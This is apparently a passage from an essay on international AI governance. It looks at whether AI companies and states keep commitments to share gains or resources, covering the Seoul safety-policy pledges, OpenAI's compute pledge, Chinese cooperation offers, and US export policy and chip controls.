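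The commitments first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul were easier to check. The 20 companies that eventually signed them promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from AI. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Publishing a policy is much easier than giving away a fifth of the profits from advanced AI, so this record probably overstates how well companies would keep a promise to share their gains.

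In 2023 OpenAI made a promise closer to a gain-sharing pledge. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team. The value of pledging a fixed share depends on whether outsiders can check the share against the total, and OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power.

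### Offers from China and the United States

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share China's experience and products, particularly with developing countries. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. That complaint fits the restrictions the United States has placed since 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China.

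Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads a model, including an American competitor, can keep that copy whatever happens later, but releasing one model does not commit a company to sharing future ones.

American leaders took this generosity as a reason to compete harder. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, President Donald Trump called it "a wake-up call" for American industry. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged American developers to release open models too, partly because such models could become global standards and so had geostrategic value.

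The United States began its own access programme the same month, the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell packages of chips, models and other technology abroad. The action plan justified the exports as a way to keep other countries from turning to America's rivals, and also called for stricter controls on what reaches adversaries. This is the kind of coalition-building that Dennis and colleagues had described, and it gives China no reason to slow down.

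China's reaction to an American chip in 2025 shows how an offer can fail even when it is made to the main rival. The United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, then agreed to allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would not get even America's third-best chips, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

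Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. China might have resisted the sales anyway because it wanted to build up its own chipmakers, but Lutnick had openly described the sales as a way to make China dependent.

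In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that the US government coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The new channel for AI incidents suggests that China may still cooperate to avoid accidents that would harm both countries. But Amodei's proposal does not offer China a share of the gains in return for holding back, and the export controls only make it harder for China to catch up if it keeps racing.
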